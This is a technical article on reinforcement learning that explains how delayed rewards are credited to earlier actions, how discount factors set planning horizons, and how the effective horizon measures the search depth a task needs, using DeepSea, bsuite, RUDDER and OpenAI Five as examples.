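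DeepSea tests more than exploration, because an agent that finds the prize still has to learn the route to it. O'Donoghue found that ERSAC did little better than a plain actor-critic when it learned from one step at a time. Learning from five steps at a time, ERSAC solved more than 60% of the grids up to depth 100, and with 25 steps it solved nearly all of them. In a separate test at depth 14, Luo found that A2C reached the prize in 12 of 15 runs but had a success rate of zero by the end of training.

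## How a late reward is traced back to the actions that earned it

When an agent first reaches DeepSea's treasure, it receives one large reward at the last step and has a record of the moves that led there. To collect the treasure again, it has to raise its estimate of the value of every move on the route, including the first. How long this takes depends on its learning rule and on how much unrelated reward it received in the same episode.

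### A reward at the end of ten steps

An agent always walks through a chain of ten states, from state 1 to state 10, and its last step brings a reward of 1. Without discounting, every state is worth 1, but the agent's estimates all start at 0.

One-step temporal-difference (TD) learning, which includes Q-learning, moves each state's estimate towards the reward just received plus the current estimate for the next state. With a learning rate of 1, the estimate moves all the way to that target. If the only reward comes after state 10, the first episode changes only state 10's estimate, because the estimates ahead of states 1 to 9 are still 0 when the agent updates them. The second episode raises the estimate for state 9, the third raises the estimate for state 8, and the estimate for state 1 doesn't rise until the tenth.

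An n-step return adds the next n rewards to an estimate of the rewards after them, so value moves back n states per episode. A whole-episode return, or Monte Carlo return, uses no estimate.

| Return used | States raised in episode 1 | States raised in episode 2 | Episode in which state 1 learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-step | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Three-step | 8 to 10 | 5 to 7 | 4 |
| Five-step | 6 to 10 | 1 to 5 | 2 |
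| Whole-episode | 1 to 10 | – | 1 |

Real agents use smaller learning rates. With one-step updates and a rate of 0.1, the estimate for state 1 is only 10⁻¹⁰ after ten episodes, and it reaches 0.55 after 100. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) states that the number of updates TD needs grows exponentially with the delay. On this chain, whether that happens depends on the learning rate. With a fixed rate of 0.1, doubling the length of the chain only doubles the number of episodes state 1 needs to reach half its true value. If the agent instead averages its targets, so that the rate falls to 1/k at the kth visit, state 1 needs roughly 9,000 episodes to reach that point, and each additional state multiplies the number by about 2.7.

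The order of the updates matters too. An agent that stored the episode and replayed it backwards could carry the reward's value back to the first state in one pass, even with one-step updates. DQN replays steps in random order. Unless its network generalises between states, value can move back only one state each time the agent refreshes the frozen copy of the network that supplies its targets. With a refresh every 1,000 steps, moving value from state 10 to state 1 takes nine refreshes, or 900 episodes of 10 steps.

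Eligibility traces are a compromise between one-step and whole-episode learning. The agent keeps a trace for every state it has visited and multiplies it by a factor λ at each step. When a reward is higher or lower than expected, the agent updates all the visited states in proportion to their traces. With λ = 0.9 in a chain of 10 states, the first state's update in the first episode is 39% as large as the last state's. In a chain of 50 states, it is only 0.6% as large.

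In *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) object that eligibility traces judge an action's relevance only by how recent it is. The most recent actions get the most credit, even if the decisive one came at the very start.

### Random rewards between action and payoff

Using the whole episode's return credits the first action with a late reward immediately, but the return also includes every reward that action did not affect. Suppose the first action determines the last reward, which is 1 after action A and 0 after action B. In between, the agent receives 100 random rewards, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, regardless of its actions. These add nothing on average, but they give the return a standard deviation of 10, ten times the difference the agent is trying to detect.

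The table shows how often the agent must try each action before the better one has a 97.7% chance of showing the higher average return. (This is the point at which the true difference equals two standard errors.)

| Random rewards in between | Standard deviation of the return | Episodes needed per action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 32 |
| 25 | 5 | 200 |
| 100 | 10 | 800 |

After ten tries of each action with 100 random rewards, A has only a 59% chance of looking better than B.

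Switching to one-step learning would not help here. If the intermediate states record which action the agent chose, the states after A and those after B have separate entries in the agent's table, and replaying the data until the estimates settled would give the same averages as before. If the intermediate states do not record the choice, A and B lead to the same state with the same estimate, so the agent cannot tell the two actions apart.

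### Tests in which the reward is easy to find

bsuite has an experiment of this form, umbrella length. Only the agent's first decision matters, namely whether to take an umbrella, and a long chain of confounding variables separates it from the result. Osband and colleagues vary the length of the chain from 1 to 100 and allow 1,000 episodes. With two options and one decision, even an agent that acts at random makes the right choice about half the time, so failure at long lengths has little to do with exploration. A companion test, umbrella features, varies the number of irrelevant inputs instead.

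The discounting chain tests whether the agent gives late rewards enough weight. In bsuite's code, the first action commits the agent to one of five chains, which pay out after 1, 3, 10, 30 or 100 steps. Four of them pay 1 and the other pays 1.1. All five are easy to try, and there is no noise. But if the best chain is the slowest, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 will value its reward at about 0.4 and prefer the chain that pays at once. (The choice of discount factor is a subject of its own.)

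In bsuite's memory length test, the agent sees a cue at the start of the episode and has to report it later. The reward follows the report immediately, so the delay is between the cue and the action rather than between the action and the reward. An agent with no memory can only guess, however well it assigns credit.

| Test | Decisive action | Reward for it arrives | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
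| Umbrella length | First | Up to 100 steps later | Irrelevant events in between |
| Discounting chain | First | 1 to 100 steps later | Weighing late rewards against early ones |
| Memory length | Last | Immediately | Remembering the cue |

The appendix to the bsuite paper confusingly lists "credit assignment" as the issue that the memory length experiment tests. The results support treating credit assignment and memory as separate issues. DQN did quite well on the credit-assignment tests but extremely poorly on memory and exploration. The recurrent actor-critic usually did worse than DQN, but it was the only agent to beat random play on memory.

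### Finding the treasure and then losing it

Luo measured discovery and mastery separately on DeepSea by recording whether an agent ever reached the goal and how often it succeeded in the final part of training. A2C, DQN and Disco103 each had 15 runs at depths 12, 14 and 16, with about 12,000 episodes per run. For comparison, a random policy had 100 runs at each depth.

| Agent | Depth 12: found, final success | Depth 14: found, final success | Depth 16: found, final success |
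| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A2C | 15 of 15, 89% | 12 of 15, 0% | 5 of 15, 0% |
| DQN | 13 of 15, 74% | 5 of 15, 8% | 3 of 15, 0% |
| Disco103 | 11 of 15, 52% | 6 of 15, 0% | 0 of 15, 0% |
| Random policy | 100 of 100, 0% | 75 of 100, 0% | 32 of 100, 0% |

At depth 14, A2C found the goal in 80% of its runs and the random policy found it in 75%, so there is no sign that A2C explored better than chance. DQN and Disco103 found it less often than the random policy, as expected of agents that learn to avoid the penalty for going right.

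The random policy found the goal more often than expected. Only 52% of runs should include fourteen correct random moves in a row at least once in 12,000 episodes, but 77% should include thirteen. At depth 16, the observed rate of 32% also fits fifteen correct moves (31%) better than sixteen (17%). Luo's log may therefore record the goal as found when the agent enters the bottom-right cell, one move before the reward. If so, some of A2C's 12 discoveries earned no reward.

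A separate set of runs removes most of this doubt, because Luo counted the reward as found only if the agent's log contained a positive return. At depth 14, A2C found the reward in 7 of 15 runs and solved none of them, while DQN found it in 5 and solved 4. These runs also address another weakness of the first experiment, whose success rates exclude the three best and three worst of the 15 runs and so could hide an occasional success.

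The delay itself probably wasn't what caused A2C to fail. Luo's version used a weighting much like an eligibility trace, with a factor of 0.95 per step and a discount factor of 0.997. If the critic predicted no reward, the first of the 14 actions would still have received about half as much credit as the last.

A more likely cause is that A2C learns from each episode once and then discards it. Random play finds the treasure about once in 12,000 episodes at this depth, and thousands of episodes that only penalize going right can easily undo the effect of one success. Luo's DQN kept its last 100,000 steps, or about 7,000 episodes, so it could learn from the same success many times. This explanation is untested because the DeepSea runs did not vary the size of the memory.

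### Return redistribution

Most agents use Q-values as a stand-in for an action's influence on the outcome. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) also covers methods that estimate this influence in other ways. Two of the best known are return redistribution and hindsight credit assignment.

RUDDER, the method of Arjona-Medina and colleagues, replaces a late reward with earlier ones that add up to the same total. It works as follows:

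1. The agent stores complete episodes together with their returns.
2. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, learns to predict the return of the whole episode. It makes a new prediction at every step, from what has happened so far.
3. Each step receives a new reward equal to the change in the prediction at that step.
4. If the final prediction is wrong, a correction at the end makes the new rewards add up to the true return.
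5. The agent learns from the new rewards instead of the original ones.

In the example with 100 random rewards, a well-trained network predicts 1 as soon as the agent chooses A, or 0 if it chooses B. The prediction then moves up or down by 1 with each random reward. Action A therefore gets a new reward of 1 immediately, and each random reward stays at the step where it occurred. The agent can judge its first action by the immediate reward alone.

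The network still has to learn this from noisy returns, but if its input shows each random event, it can learn what each one contributes and so needs fewer episodes than averaging does. A linear model of this task has 102 unknowns, so about 100 varied episodes would determine them all, compared with the 1,600 that averaging needs. Arjona-Medina and colleagues give a similar example, in which a watch repairer wants to know whether a certain brand is worth repairing. Delivery costs vary with the weather, among other things, and once the repairer has learned that pattern, he needs fewer sales to estimate the costs specific to the brand.

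In every episode, the new rewards add up to the same total as the original rewards, so every policy keeps its expected return and the optimal policies stay the same. This holds even if the network predicts badly, although poor predictions slow learning. In the ideal case, the expected future reward after any action is 0. An action's average immediate reward then equals its original Q-value, apart from an offset that depends only on the state and so doesn't affect which action is best.

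RUDDER gives the network the differences between consecutive states. Suppose an agent has to pick up a key early on to open a door at the end. If the input showed at every step whether the agent has the key, the network could leave its prediction of the reward unchanged until the last step, and picking up the key would get no credit. The differences show the key only at the step when the agent picks it up, so the network has to store that event, and its prediction changes at that step.

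One of the paper's tests, Trace-Back, uses a 15 by 15 grid and lasts 20 steps, but only the first two affect the reward. Moving up and then right gives −50 at the second step and 150 at the end. Any other first two moves give 50 at the second step and nothing later. RUDDER solved the task much faster than eligibility traces and several forms of reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to guide the agent. RUDDER's advantage grew with the delay.

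The Atari results are more mixed. Arjona-Medina and colleagues added RUDDER to PPO and compared it with PPO alone on 52 games, with three runs per game. RUDDER had the higher final score in 29 games and PPO in 23. The gains were large on four games the researchers picked out for their delayed rewards. In Bowling, for example, where the reward comes more than 200 frames after the roll begins, RUDDER raised the score from 56 to 192. But in Gopher, the score fell from about 103,000 to 23,000 with RUDDER.

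The paper attributes most of the failures to the LSTM, which learned slowly in Breakout and produced spurious rewards in Hero. It also warns that RUDDER may not help when rewards arrive soon after the actions that earned them, and that LSTMs have trouble with very long sequences.

### Hindsight and counterfactual credit

A Q-function predicts what will follow from an action. Harutyunyan and colleagues instead ask how likely it is, given what happened later, that the agent took that action. They compare this hindsight probability h with π, the policy's original probability of taking the action. If h/π is above 1, the action made the outcome more likely, and if h/π is 1, the action made no difference.

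The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average choice. Leaving aside any immediate reward, it equals the average, over episodes played with the policy, of

Σ (h/π − 1) × (discounted later reward),

where h for each reward is the probability of the action given the state in which the agent received that reward.

Suppose the agent in the noisy example chooses A half the time, and the intermediate states look the same after either action. Seeing one of those states gives no information about the first choice, so h/π is 1 and the random rewards all get a weight of 0. The final state with the reward of 1 occurs only after A. There, h is 1 for A and 0 for B, which makes the weights +1 and −1. Half of all episodes end in that state, so the advantage is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Both values are correct, and the random rewards add no noise. A single episode also updates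 both actions, including the one the agent did not take.

The agent can learn h through supervised learning, by training a network to predict the earlier action from the earlier and later states. This is usually simpler than predicting whole future states, since there are far fewer actions than states.

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested almost the same situation on very short chains. An agent that learned from three-step returns failed because it based its estimates on states that looked alike. Learning from whole-episode returns worked, but less well as the noise increased. The hindsight method performed best. A second version of the hindsight method, which conditions on the return instead of the state, did only about as well as whole-episode learning because it had to model the noise to interpret the return.

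The example depends on the intermediate states looking alike. If each state revealed the first action, h would be 1 or 0 at every step, and all the noise would return. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (Selvakumar, 2026) explains that COCOA, a later method, avoids this by conditioning on the rewarding event instead of the full state. A random reward of +1 is equally likely after A and after B, so its weight is 0 again.

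Counterfactual credit assignment, which Selvakumar also summarises, lets the baseline use information about later events. If the random rewards in an episode total +12, the baseline can include that 12, and subtracting it from the return leaves the part that depends on the agent's choice. However, the baseline must not use anything the action caused. If it included the final reward, subtracting the baseline would remove the effect the agent is trying to measure.

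All these methods need a learned model accurate enough to help. In *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2021) write that the original method left practical questions open, including how to learn the hindsight probabilities efficiently from limited data.

### Testing for causes directly

Selvakumar's method doesn't use a learned model on small tasks. It counts how often each part of the state changes after each action, then uses a statistical test to check whether the rates differ between actions. If a part changes equally often whatever the agent does, the method treats it as noise, or as a clock if it changes at nearly every step. The method gives credit only to decisions that control some part of the state, and keeps a running average of the returns that followed each one.

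Selvakumar compared this method with RUDDER on a version of the watch-repair task in which one decision at the start determines the return 50 steps later. Over 20 runs, the new method needed 1,532 episodes on average and RUDDER needed 3,327. One slow run of 7,757 episodes raised the new method's average, and the other 19 averaged about 1,205. The test also identified the task's true causal structure in every run.

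The task suits the method unusually well because it has two actions, a few state variables and one decision that matters. The test could establish by counting what RUDDER's network had to learn from examples. Selvakumar considers the test intractable for language-model agents and instead uses a fixed rule that picks out the steps at which the agent changed something.

### Before the first reward

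None of these methods can assign credit for a reward the agent has never received. If every return so far is 0, RUDDER's network learns to predict 0 at every step, and all the redistributed rewards are 0. Hindsight methods multiply their weights by rewards of 0. In the Atari experiments, RUDDER did not start training its network until it had at least 32 stored samples and had encountered different returns. It scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge, as did PPO alone, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues attributed this to exploration problems.

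On DeepSea, better credit assignment could even do harm at this stage, because a perfect method would trace each penalty to the move right that caused it, and the agent would learn to go left sooner.

The first few successes may not be enough to train a hindsight model either, since after one success and thousands of failures it has only one successful example to learn from. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023), a later paper on hindsight methods, points out that credit is hard to allocate early in training, when the policy's actions carry little information about the return.

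Arjona-Medina and colleagues distinguish three stages in learning from a delayed reward: discovering it, keeping information about it, and learning to obtain it reliably. Redistribution addresses only the last stage. RUDDER adds some extra random exploration to help discover the reward, avoiding actions to which the policy gives very low probability. It keeps information about the reward in a memory that favours episodes with unusual returns, the kind of storage A2C lacked in Luo's experiment. The paper also suggests filling this memory with games played by human experts, so that the agent does not have to find the first reward by itself.

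## The horizon set by the discount factor

An agent can know exactly which moves earned a late reward and still prefer other moves, because the discount factor γ scales the value of a reward k steps away by γ^k. Researchers often convert γ into a number of steps, 1/(1 − γ), and call this the effective horizon, as *POMRL* (2022) does. Laidlaw and colleagues use the same phrase for a measure of how much search a task needs, so "discount horizon" is a clearer name for 1/(1 − γ).

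### From a discount factor to a number of steps

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever. Its discounted return is the sum of the weights,

W = 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + …

An endless stream of rewards of 1, one per step, has the discounted value W = 1 + γ + γ² + ⋯. Multiplying W by γ gives the same series without its first term, so γW = W − 1 and W = 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the stream is worth as much as 100 undiscounted rewards of 1.

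The weights have no cutoff at step 100, however, and 37% of the total weight lies beyond it. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) notes that tree-search planners such as UCT usually look ahead 1/(1 − γ) steps, so they can ignore more than a third of the possible return.

Two other measures make the fading more explicit. The half-life is the delay at which a reward loses half its value. Solving γ^h = 1/2 gives h = ln 2 / −ln γ, or roughly 0.69 times the discount horizon when γ is close to 1. The error-based horizon is the number of steps after which all remaining rewards together are worth less than some chosen error ε. If no reward exceeds 1, the rewards after the first n steps are worth at most γ^n/(1 − γ), which is below ε once

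n > ln(1/(ε(1 − γ))) / −ln γ.

| γ | Discount horizon | Half-life | Steps until the rest is worth less than 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 917 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 11,508 |

### What the treasure is worth after discounting

In bsuite's DeepSea at depth 50, the agent gets the treasure on the last of 50 moves to the right, so the treasure's discounted value at the start is γ^49. Each move to the right has a penalty of 0.0002, and the discounted penalties total 0.0002 × (1 − γ^50)/(1 − γ). Always moving left has a value of 0.

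| γ | Treasure | Penalties | Best first move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.000018 | 0.0010 | Left |
| 0.9 | 0.0057 | 0.0020 | Right |
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.0079 | Right |
| 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.0098 | Right |

An agent that knows the whole grid goes right for a prize 50 steps away when γ = 0.9, even though the discount horizon is only 10 steps. When γ = 0.8, the same agent goes left. The switch comes at about γ = 0.877, a discount horizon of about eight steps. This threshold depends on the penalty as well as the distance. Without a penalty, any γ above 0 would in principle be enough to make the agent go right.

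In practice, a neural network might not learn the right choice at γ = 0.9. The two first moves differ in value by less than 0.004, and small errors in the network's estimates could easily hide the difference. At γ = 0.99 the difference is 0.60.

Coin-toss exploration takes just as long whatever the value of γ, so a longer horizon does not help an agent find the treasure. Before the first success, a higher γ only gives the later penalties more weight. An agent that has learned only about the penalties would value the full route at −0.0098 with γ = 0.999 and at −0.0020 with γ = 0.9.

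A short horizon can, however, prevent deep exploration from working, because an agent discounts the rewards it imagines as well as those it has found. At depth 250, an imagined reward of 1 is worth 0.08 at the start with γ = 0.99 and 0.78 with γ = 0.999. O'Donoghue used γ = 0.999 at that depth.

*Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) reports a similar effect in tasks where the agent can gather information before deciding. The experiments compared a planner that optimizes only for reward with one that also optimizes for information. With γ = 0.9, the two behaved identically, making about two observations on a bandit task and six on a diagnosis task. With γ = 0.99, the second planner's success rate was 22 percentage points higher on the bandit task and 7 points higher on the diagnosis task. Most of the change came between γ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99. On a third task,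 which had only one kind of observation, both planners succeeded at least 99% of the time at every γ tested.

### Less noise, if the reward comes soon

Despite these risks, practitioners often choose a shorter horizon than the task's own, partly because distant rewards add noise to the return.

The earlier example, in which 100 random rewards separate an action from its payoff, shows when this helps. In a second version, the payoff comes immediately, before the random rewards. The table shows roughly how many times the agent must try each action to tell them apart, by the same standard as before.

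| γ | Action's reward comes before the noise | Action's reward comes after the noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 800 | 800 |
| 0.99 | 340 | 2,600 |
| 0.9 | 34 | 60 billion |

Discounting reduces the noise in both versions. In the second column, it leaves the action's reward intact, so learning becomes much faster. In the third column, it shrinks that reward even more than the noise. A shorter horizon therefore makes learning easier when actions have their main effects soon, and much harder when they come late.

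### Overfitting to a poor model

Jiang and colleagues give another reason to plan with a lower discount factor, which applies even when the planner makes no computational errors. Their agent estimates a model of the environment from data, then computes the best policy for that model. They distinguish the discount factor used to judge the policy, γ_eval, from the one used to plan, γ. When the model is inaccurate, planning with a γ below γ_eval can give a policy that scores better under γ_eval.

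Their explanation resembles that of overfitting in statistics, where a flexible model fits chance patterns in a small dataset. For a fixed reward function, they count the policies that could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. With γ = 0, barring ties, only the policy that takes the largest immediate reward in each state can be optimal. Raising γ never removes a policy from the set. With S states and A actions, the set contains at least A^(S−2) of the A^S possible policies when γ is close enough to 1, unless every state offers the same maximum reward. A long horizon therefore gives the planner many more ways to fit errors in its model.

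Jiang and colleagues also prove a bound on the resulting loss. It is easier to read with h = 1/(1 − γ) for the planning horizon and h_eval for the horizon used in evaluation. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent has n samples of every action in every state, the loss is at most

(h_eval − h) + 2h² √(log(2SA|Π|/δ) / 2n),

with probability at least 1 − δ, where |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal. The first term is the loss from ignoring distant rewards, and it falls as h grows. The second is the loss from errors in the model, and it grows at least as fast as h². If |Π| stayed constant, the value of h that minimises the bound would be proportional to √n, so doubling it would take four times as much data.

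The bound is too loose for choosing γ directly. With γ_eval = 0.99 and γ = 0.6, the first term alone is 97.5, while no policy can lose more than 100. In experiments, which are better evidence, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random tasks with 10 states and two actions, and estimated a model for each from 5 to 50 random trajectories of ten steps. Although γ_eval was 0.99, the best planning γ averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, rising with more data. These values correspond to discount horizons of two or three steps, compared with 100 for γ_eval.

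These horizons were probably short in large part because of the tasks. Each action led to one of five randomly chosen states out of ten, so the effects of a choice soon faded. Rewards were also plentiful, and neither property holds in DeepSea. But the pattern also appeared in RockSample, a larger benchmark in which UCT plans with an accurate simulator and a limited number of simulated trajectories. An intermediate search depth always worked best, and the best depth increased as the number of trajectories rose from 5,000 to 100,000. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) likewise found that, on random tasks with intermediate amounts of data, a bound on the loss was tightest at intermediate values of γ.

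For small problems, Jiang and colleagues suggest choosing γ by cross-validation. The agent builds a model from part of its data, plans with several values of γ, and tests each policy in a model built from the rest. In their experiments, this came close to the best fixed γ at every dataset size. Cross-validation would not help on DeepSea before the agent first reaches the treasure, because neither part of the data would contain it.

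### When a short horizon loses little

*On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari, 2016) identifies properties of a task that limit the loss from a short horizon when the model is accurate. One is action variation, which measures how much the choice of action can change the probabilities of the next state. It ranges from 0, if actions never affect the next state, to 2, if some state has two actions that never lead to the same next state. At 0, an agent can use γ = 0 without loss, since its actions influence only the immediate reward. DeepSea has an action variation of 2. Another is value-function variation, the difference in optimal value between the best state and the worst.

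Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, extend this analysis to estimated models. They split the loss into bias, which comes from planning with a short horizon in the correct model, and variance, which comes from errors in the estimated model. They measure action variation only in states where the policies they compare disagree, which gives a tighter bound on the bias. Their bound on the total loss still depends on the true model, so they offer it as a guide to choosing γ rather than a formula.

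Lefebvre and Durand also use the Blackwell discount factor, the point above which raising γ no longer changes the optimal policy. On DeepSea at depth 50 it is about 0.877. To see how it depends on what the agent can observe, they generated 10,000 random tasks with ten states and merged the states into fewer and fewer observations. The Blackwell factor tended to fall as observations became less informative. With only one observation, the agent could not tell any states apart and the factor was 0.

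A second experiment used PPO on CartPole, where an agent gets a reward of 1 for every step it keeps a pole balanced on a cart. Lefebvre and Durand trained ten agents for each combination of five discount factors, from 0 to 0.98, and three levels of sensor noise. Without noise, the longest horizon worked best. With moderate noise, a shorter one could do better, and with heavy noise no agent learned the task. This is modest evidence about deep reinforcement learning, since it comes from one task with dense reward.

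Poor observations do not always call for a short horizon. In the bandit and diagnosis tasks, the agent could also see only part of the situation, but it could learn more by making further observations, which was worthwhile only with γ near 0.99. Agents in the merged-state experiment could not do this because they acted on their latest observation alone.

### Long horizons in OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in April 2019, provides a test at a much larger scale. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, express its discount horizon in game time by multiplying 1/(1 − γ) by 0.133 seconds, the length of one step. They took a skilled agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training with different horizons. Longer horizons gave higher win rates against the original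 agent, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes, or at most about 5,400 steps), but the gains diminished.

The main training run raised the horizon from 60 seconds to 840, though the last increase may not have been necessary. In a second run, Rerun, Berner and colleagues trained an agent from scratch and raised its horizon only from 180 to 360 seconds. They stopped when it won over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five. Rerun also benefited from a settled design, so its win rate does not show that 360 seconds is the better choice.

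Lengthening the horizon during training fits Jiang and colleagues' argument that an agent should look further ahead as its knowledge improves. For a related reason, Berner and colleagues started their test from a trained agent. They expected only highly skilled agents to plan for the long term.

Published figures for this project use more than one measure. OpenAI said an earlier increase in γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 raised the half-life from 46 seconds to five minutes. The corresponding discount horizons are 67 seconds and 7.4 minutes.

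The discount horizon was also far longer than the stretch of play used in each update. According to *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019), training passed gradients back through only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds. The advantage estimates used a factor of 0.95 per step, which reduces a reward's direct influence to about a third after 20 steps. The agents therefore had to learn about distant consequences mostly through predictions of future reward, as in one-step learning on the ten-state chain. They also received a shaped reward during the game, so these results concern credit assignment and provide little evidence about finding a rare reward.

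### How the amount of data grows with the horizon

To study how much harder a long horizon makes learning, theorists usually assume a generative model, a simulator that lets the agent sample any action in any state. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that this removes the need for exploration and leaves only the statistical problem.

For rewards between 0 and 1, the number of samples needed for a policy within ε of the optimal return is of order

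SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²),

times a logarithmic factor. Azar and Munos (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, gave upper and lower bounds of this form for estimating the optimal Q-function. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, found gaps in a 2013 version of the lower-bound proof. They prove matching bounds for finding a good policy, up to a constant, when the agent fixes the number of samples of each action in advance. Their upper bound covers every meaningful value of ε and needs only the simplest method, which is to estimate a model and plan in it.

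Exploration does not necessarily change the exponent. Ma and Lee prove that, for small enough ε, the number of suboptimal steps EUBRL takes is of the same order, up to logarithmic factors, and nearly matches the lower bound.

According to the formula, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the number of samples by 1,000. Much of this increase occurs because the largest possible return also rises, from 10 to 100, which makes a fixed ε a stricter requirement. If the allowed error is instead a fixed share x of the largest return, then ε = x/(1 − γ) and the formula becomes SA/((1 − γ)x²), which grows only tenfold. Counting episodes of 1/(1 − γ) steps instead of single steps gives SA/x², which does not depend on the horizon.

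This conversion is only a rough guide, because simulator samples are not the same as episodes. It also assumes that no single reward exceeds 1, which is a small share of the largest return when the horizon is long. In DeepSea, by contrast, nearly the whole return comes in a single step. In *Open Problem* (2018), Jiang and Agarwal asked whether long horizons are harder without such hidden assumptions, and conjectured that the number of episodes must grow in proportion to the number of steps in each.

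Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) disproved this in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* They assume only that rewards are nonnegative and add up to at most 1 per episode. The number of episodes their algorithm needs grows polynomially with S, A and 1/ε, but only logarithmically with episode length. The algorithm evaluates many policies at once by reusing recorded transitions to simulate new episodes.

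Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, remove even the logarithm. If the environment follows the same rules at every step, the total regret of their algorithm over K episodes is of order

√(SAK) + S⁸A³,

ignoring logarithms of S, A and K. For large K, this matches the best possible rate for problems in which every episode has a single step.

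A deep task can still be hard under a "horizon-free" bound, because the number of states can grow with depth. DeepSea at depth 50 has 1,275 reachable cells and two actions, so S⁸A³ is about 6 × 10²⁵. Regret cannot exceed about 1 per episode, so the guarantee is uninformative until the agent has played far more than the 10¹⁵ episodes that random search takes. On the 50-step lock, S itself is about 10¹⁵, so even the smaller term √(SAK) gives no useful guarantee until K reaches the same order of magnitude.

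## The effective horizon as the depth of search a task needs

Random exploration takes exponentially long on DeepSea and on the lock, yet PPO and DQN explore at random and learn many games. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed the effective horizon, H, to explain the difference. H is roughly the number of steps an agent must search exhaustively before it can leave the rest of the episode to random play. It is unrelated to the discount horizon from the previous section.

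### Searching k steps, then playing at random

The definition of H rests on a simple algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP). It works on deterministic tasks that always start in the same state, with A actions and T steps per episode. GORP chooses the T actions one at a time. To choose the action for step i, it does the following:

1. It lists all A^k possible sequences of k actions.
2. For each sequence, it plays m episodes. In each one it repeats the i − 1 actions it has already chosen, takes the k actions in the sequence, and then acts at random until the end.
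3. It averages the total reward from step i onwards over the m episodes.
4. It keeps the first action of the sequence with the highest average, discards the rest of the sequence, and moves on to step i + 1.

Suppose a task has 50 steps and two actions, and GORP uses k = 3 and m = 16. It plays 8 × 16 = 128 episodes for each of its 50 choices, which makes 6,400 episodes or 320,000 steps. In general the number of steps is

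T² × A^k × m = T² × A^(k + log_A m).

The exponent in the example is 3 + 4 = 7. H is the smallest exponent with which GORP has at least an even chance of returning an optimal policy. It combines search depth with the number of random rollouts, because searching one step deeper takes as much effort as multiplying the number of rollouts by A.

### When random play points the right way

GORP can succeed with k = 1 if the action that is best when the agent plays randomly afterwards is also best when it plays perfectly. This condition often fails. Suppose an agent chooses between two rooms. In the left room, one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. In the right room, both actions give 0.6. Random play averages 0.5 in the left room, so the random policy's Q-function is higher for the right room, even though the best return is in the left.

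One step of value iteration corrects the mistake. It recalculates each action's value assuming the agent will choose the best action at the next step and act randomly only after that. The left room is then worth 1.

Laidlaw and colleagues write Q¹ for the random policy's Q-function, Q² for the result of applying one step of Q-value iteration (QVI) to Q¹, and so on. A task is k-QVI-solvable if every policy that acts greedily on Q^k is optimal. The two rooms are 2-QVI-solvable but not 1-QVI-solvable. Q^k is the value of an action followed by the best k − 1 further actions and then random play. GORP estimates this value, so with enough rollouts it solves any k-QVI-solvable task.

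In the worst case, k has to equal T. Laidlaw and colleagues prove this with a lock that gives a reward of 1 for only one sequence of T actions, and a decoy that gives 3/4 immediately for a wrong first action. If two actions are available at each step and GORP searches T − 1 steps, it values the correct first action at only 1/2, because it picks the last action at random. It therefore takes the decoy unless it searches all T steps.

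At the other extreme, deterministic tasks whose only reward is 1 for reaching a goal are all 1-QVI-solvable. After an action, random play has some chance of success if and only if the goal is still reachable, so an action that leads to a dead end never has the highest value when another action keeps the goal reachable.

*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves the same result for a language model that writes a solution to a maths problem and gets a reward only if the answer is correct. Each added token produces a new text, so the states form a tree. The paper describes earlier findings about the random policy's values as mainly empirical, but the 2023 theorem on goal tasks already covers this case.

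Being 1-QVI-solvable does not make a task easy. The lock without a decoy has this property too, but GORP needs an enormous number of rollouts to see any reward. If random play reaches the goal with probability at least p after every action that leaves it reachable, then

H ≤ 1 + log_A(ln(2T)/p).

The 2023 paper includes a small gridworld task with three actions and 100 steps, in which p is about 0.00137. The formula gives H ≤ 8.5, while a more detailed calculation gives H < 1.64, which corresponds to about two rollouts per action. The formula's bound is loose because p describes the worst state from which the goal is still reachable, and GORP may never enter that state.

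### The gap between the best action and the next best

For other rewards, the number of rollouts depends on how clearly the best action stands out. Let Δ be the gap in Q^k between the best action and the next best, and let V⋆ be the highest return still available from the state. If the task is k-QVI-solvable and no reward is negative, then

H ≤ k + max log_A(Q^k × V⋆ / Δ²) + log_A(6 ln(2TA^k)).

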